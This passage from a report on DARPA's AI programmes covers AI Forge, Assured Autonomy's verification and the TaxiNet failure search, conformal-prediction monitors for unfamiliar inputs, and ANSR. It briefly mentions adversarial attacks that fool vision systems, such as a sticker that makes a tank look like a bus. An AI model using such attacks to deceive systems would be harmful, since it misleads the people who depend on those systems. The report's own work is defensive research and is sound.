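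DARPA doesn't claim on that page to have met either goal. The page describes aims rather than results, so the omission is only weak evidence of failure. But DARPA would have had good reason to mention it if it had cut clearance vetting to a week.

Other work did reach the rest of the Pentagon. Turek said DARPA passed algorithms for detecting manipulated images and video to the Joint AI Center, which assessed and demonstrated them. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, built defences against attacks such as a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA released open-source tools from this work and gave some to the Joint AI Center's successor. Turek called the defences state of the art but gave no figures.

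Nearly all this evidence comes from DARPA or from people who worked on its programmes. Even the Naval Research Laboratory, which Gunning and Aha call XAI's "independent government evaluator", is part of the Defense Department. None of these assessments covers the campaign as a whole.

### AI Forward and AI Forge

DARPA followed AI Next with AI Forward, the initiative behind Kathleen Fisher's two workshops in 2023. In *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*, Luckenbaugh quotes Turek on a "fundamental gap" between commercial AI and what the Defense Department needed. DARPA wanted a better theory of what AI can and can't do, engineering methods that work outside the laboratory, and systems that work well with people. It used ideas from the workshops in new AI Exploration projects.

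AI Forge is a bigger change. The programme gives university researchers computing power and credits to use models from frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced its public launch on 1 June 2026, in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), with Matthew Marge as programme manager. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also provided access to their models for DARPA's earlier AI Cyber Challenge.

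Universities apply through a forum run by the nonprofit Riverside Research. Each may submit one proposal per cycle, and the best teams pitch to a council led by DARPA. Winners get 12 months for their projects. In a June letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge had suggested projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million. AI Forge began with three research areas (interpretability, control and adversarial robustness), and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now lists assurance as a fourth.

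In AI Forge, companies build the powerful systems, and DARPA pays universities to make them understandable, reliable and secure enough for military use. This premise is very different from that of 2018, when Walker and Highnam thought second-wave AI had serious limits and that DARPA should pioneer what came next. One of Highnam's reasons was that collecting and labelling enough data was "prohibitively costly". Language models avoided much of the labelling, because the next word in a text serves as the label.

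Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, argues, much as Fisher and Turek did in 2024, that the market alone won't produce what national security requires, which he calls "verifiable trust under fire". He may underrate the market, since banks and hospitals also want AI that is reliable and hard to hack. His argument is stronger for conditions that few commercial customers face, such as an enemy state trying to corrupt a system during a battle.

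Some of the aims have lasted, including explanation and defence against adversaries, which were already on Highnam's 2019 list. The biggest change is in who pays for the underlying technology. Marge wants to take advantage of "$3T already spent", about 1,500 times the announced budget of AI Next. But this makes DARPA depend on the companies for access, and eight of them helped to draw up the problems that universities will study. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

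## Assured Autonomy: proving and monitoring the safety of machines that learn

Engineers usually show that a vehicle is safe by following a strict standard while they build it and then testing whether it complies. In DARPA (2017), the announcement of Assured Autonomy, Sandeep Neema objected that the existing standards were meant mainly for systems with a human in the loop and were written on the assumption that a system would not "learn and evolve" once it was in use. For example, engineers knew how to assure the safety of electronic brakes that a computer applies when a driver presses a pedal, but they had no comparable way to assure the safety of brakes that a neural network applies when it detects an obstacle.

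One alternative is to let the machine drive and count its accidents. But if human drivers have a given kind of accident once every N miles, a machine has to drive about 3N miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Neema's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), the slides from DARPA's briefing for bidders, cites a RAND estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it offered "very little confidence" about rare disasters.

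Neema came to DARPA from Vanderbilt University and was a programme manager in I2O from July 2016 to September 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. He worked on the intersection of AI and cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines that act in the physical world. Besides Assured Autonomy, he conceived a programme on designing such systems and another on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He then returned to Vanderbilt. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's test office, lists William Martin as project lead that May, so Neema seems to have handed over the programme before he left DARPA.

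### Evidence with conditions attached

Neema proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers provide provisional evidence at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor and update that evidence while the system is in use.

The evidence is provisional because it holds only under certain conditions. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a car will stop in time as long as its camera's distance estimates are off by no more than two metres. A monitor on the car then checks for signs that the condition has failed. If it has, a guard takes over, perhaps by slowing the car down. Both the proof and the monitor's reports feed into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system meets its safety goals. Engineers traditionally finished writing the assurance case before a system went into service, but Neema wanted software to re-evaluate it during operation.

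He divided the work into four technical areas and gave example targets for each. The phases were to last 18, 15 and 15 months.

| Technical area | Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for assurance | Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned parts | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned parts | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned parts | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned parts |
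| Monitoring and control | Extra computing resources for monitors | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Dynamic assurance | Pieces of conditional evidence | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Integration and experimentation | Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as its speed. The last target would have left only 10 to 100 physical trials. Neema labelled the numbers as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own measures, so they show his ambition but aren't a fair basis for judging the programme's results.

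The example vehicle in the slides was a robot ship that would first have to avoid collisions under the rules of the sea, and later trail a vessel trying to get away. Boeing and Northrop Grumman supplied the programme's test vehicles. Neema told Inside Defense that Boeing's test beds included a modified Cessna and ground-based software rigs. *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, a page by a member of Vanderbilt's team, lists air, land and sea as the programme's domains. DARPA barred the suppliers of test vehicles from contracts in the other three areas, which made it harder for a company to set a test that suited its own tools.

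Vanderbilt's team, led by Janos Sztipanovits, worked on rare failures and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Galois, Launchbury's company, worked on a safety and verification framework for several kinds of vehicle, as it describes in *Assured Learning*. A contractor in Malibu, California, worked on assurance cases. Its contract grew from a potential $10.0 million to $12.6 million, and its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024, according to HigherGov.

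Assured Autonomy was small compared with the $2 billion AI Next campaign. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. Within DARPA's applied research project on AI, though, only Explainable AI had a larger request for 2020.

### Proving that a control loop is safe

Suppose that a vehicle's state x records its position, heading and speed. At each step a neural network π chooses an action, and the vehicle moves to a new state:

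x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here f describes the vehicle's physics and w represents disturbances such as wind. The system is safe if it never enters an unsafe state from any allowed starting state under any allowed disturbances.

No number of test drives can settle this, because there are infinitely many starting states. Reachability analysis covers them all at once. The software begins with the set of all allowed starting states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps with the unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

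The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the software uses simpler shapes that are slightly too big. As a result, it can raise false alarms, but it will never pass an unsafe model.

For example, a plane might start within 1 metre of a taxiway's centreline and have to stay within 1.5 metres. At each step the controller removes half the error, and wind adds at most 0.1 metres, so after one step the plane can be at most 0.6 metres off. But a crude tool might treat the error and the steering as unrelated and add their worst cases to the wind's: 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 metres. It would then report a violation that can't happen. Better tools keep track of how the steering depends on the error, which takes more computation.

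Neural networks make the computation much harder. Many have units that switch on or off depending on the input, and each on-off pattern gives the network a different formula. A hundred units have up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. Tools can rule out many of these, but the difficulty still tends to grow quickly as networks get larger.

### Searching for failures: TaxiNet

Guided simulation is used to search for failures rather than to cover every case. Engineers write the safety requirement as a formula and specify a range of conditions. Software then picks conditions from that range, runs them in a simulator, and scores each run by how narrowly it met the requirement or how badly it broke it. If a plane has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a run in which it strays by 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one in which it strays by 4 metres scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these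 scores to move towards conditions that cause failures.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental system Boeing had developed for Assured Autonomy. The team, from Boeing and two University of California campuses, lists the programme among its funders. TaxiNet's neural network uses pictures from a camera on the plane's right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-coded controller then steers the plane.

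The team used a tool called VerifAI with the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they couldn't target conditions they knew were missing from the training data. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the plane's starting position and angle. The plane could start up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. It then had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

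TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1% of them. These results show that something was badly wrong, but they aren't estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport, since real planes don't usually start 8 metres off the line in a storm.

To find out what, the researchers plotted the scores against each condition:

- TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim.
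- It veered off about 1,350 to 1,500 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.
- It did badly on some clear afternoons, although the picture was bright and sharp.

The last of these was puzzling because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, which showed that the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

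Next they retrained the network on new sets of images, each the same size as the original set.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

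Retraining on varied conditions fixed the problems with light and clouds. The extra images helped at the intersection, but the plane still typically strayed several metres there, and it performed worse than before on the rest of the runway. The difference between 0.6% and 0.5% is about four runs in 4,000, so it may be due to chance.

Adding failures to an existing training set was less successful. When Fremont and colleagues trained the randomly retrained version on 20% more images, all from around the intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. When the extra images were ordinary ones, it rose to 85%. Training a network on more examples of a known failure can therefore make it worse overall.

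The researchers said that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. The experiment is good evidence that guided simulation finds real faults and helps to explain them, but much weaker evidence that engineers can then fix them.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Since testing will miss some failures, Neema also wanted monitors that would notice when a vehicle had left the conditions it was trained for. One way to build such a monitor is conformal prediction. Engineers first choose a score for how strange an input looks, such as its distance from the nearest training images. They then compute the score for n familiar inputs that they kept out of training, called the calibration set. When a new input arrives, the monitor calculates

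p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and only one is at least as large as the new score. Then p = (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is 0.02 or less, it will flag this input.

The method guarantees a limit on false alarms. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the chance that p will be 0.02 or less is at most 2%. This holds whatever score the engineers chose and however complicated the network is, so the method is attractive where proofs are not feasible.

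But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs. That depends on the score, and a poor score may rate a strange picture as ordinary. Also, p is not the probability that the network is right. If the calibration set had included plenty of afternoon shadows, a monitor could have rated them as familiar while TaxiNet still misread them.

A camera that takes 10 pictures a second would also set off about 12 false alarms a minute at this threshold. They would probably come in bursts, because neighbouring frames look alike. Engineers can lower the threshold, but with 99 calibration scores p can't go below 0.01. To get down to one false alarm in 10,000 pictures, they need at least 9,999 scores.

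### Large networks, cameras and simulators

DARPA (2020) acknowledged that formal safety assurances still lagged behind the rest of the technology. They are hard to provide for TaxiNet because it has 24 layers and takes a photograph as input, so a full proof would have to cover a huge number of possible pictures. It's also unclear what engineers should prove, because they can state exactly where the plane must be but have no formula for what counts as a picture of a taxiway.

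*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) offers a way around both problems, with TaxiNet as its example. The method leaves the network out of the proof and uses simplified models of the controller and the plane to work out which position estimates the network would have to give for the plane to stay safe. This gives engineers a precise requirement for the network's output without their having to define a taxiway. They still have to show that the network meets the requirement or monitor whether it does. The proof also divides position and heading into a limited number of steps, whereas a real plane moves smoothly.

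AI has since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, which may make it easier to prove things about large systems. This progress may help less with specifying what to prove. A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and that statement is missing for cameras.

A separate problem is that simulators differ from the real world. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a test in "light rain" might have been run in dry weather. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extended a similar method from simulation to physical tests with a self-driving car. Physical tests can reveal where a simulator is inaccurate, but only in the situations that someone stages, and they bring back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

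### What others took up

DARPA promised to make the programme's tools publicly available for commercial and military use, and its *Assured Autonomy* directs readers to a website that lists them. By 2022 DARPA credited the programme with tools that explore a system's behaviour through proof and simulation, monitors with strategies for recovery, and a framework for assurance cases.

The signs of official interest are modest. The Pentagon's test office listed the programme among its projects of interest in 2022, and Neema briefed a National Academies (2023) committee on it after leaving DARPA. Neither means that a regulator has accepted this kind of evidence or that a military service has fielded a vehicle because of it. Boeing, a large manufacturer, was willing to have outsiders look for faults in its prototype, which is useful but falls well short of adoption.

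### Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning

Neema's last programme at DARPA was a response to the weaknesses of Assured Autonomy. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals, says that engineers had become quicker at finding defects in machine learning but could repair them only by retraining, which isn't guaranteed to work. Monitors could keep a vehicle safe by switching to a fallback, but a drone that keeps abandoning its task as a precaution is not much use. Both criticisms are consistent with TaxiNet and the false-alarm calculations.

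ANSR's hypothesis was that the learning itself had to change. Neural networks cope well with messy sensor data but are hard to analyse. Symbolic methods, with their explicit rules, are easier to analyse but cope badly with the unexpected. DARPA sketched a way to combine them:

1. Train a neural network on data in the usual way.
2. Search for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or small programs, that reproduces the same data.
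3. Combine the two descriptions, measure how well they do together, and adjust the network.
4. Repeat until the symbolic description stops changing.

The result would include a part that engineers could read and check against a specification. Launchbury had hoped for something close to this from a third wave.

DARPA based its confidence on a few early results. In one, a system learned its behaviour as a small, readable program and avoided crashes in an environment it hadn't seen before. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were in a scene, and accuracy in several cases was 30–40% above the baseline. These were separate demonstrations on narrow tasks. DARPA wanted a drone that could do something much harder, which was to scout a crowded city on its own, tell fighters from civilians, and build a picture of the area for soldiers. The drone would also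 carry a payload it could use against a target, under human supervision.

ANSR also had a red team to attack the other teams' safety claims. It would change details such as the types of people and vehicles in a scene and how they moved. DARPA's target was a performance loss of less than 5%. This is a better test than most in Assured Autonomy's plan because it checks whether the assurance can be trusted.

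One of DARPA's arguments for the programme has held up poorly. In 2022 it called the trend towards ever larger models "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data they needed, but companies kept building larger models, which became far more capable. The narrower point, that a drone in combat can't rely on a data centre, is still sound.

Alvaro Velasquez had taken over as manager by September 2023, when DARPA announced in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) that it had selected the teams. SRI, which had one of the teams, reports in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* that its share of the funding was $5.4 million. DARPA's budget for the programme rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in 2026. Forecast International attributes the fall to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end.

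The original plan began with simulations in gaming environments and ended with live exercises at military sites, including feedback from soldiers. The last phase would end in January 2027, counting from the start date that DARPA gave bidders for their budgets. Until those exercises produce results, the case for ANSR rests mostly on its diagnosis of what went wrong with retraining and fallbacks, and that diagnosis doesn't show that a hybrid system would do better.
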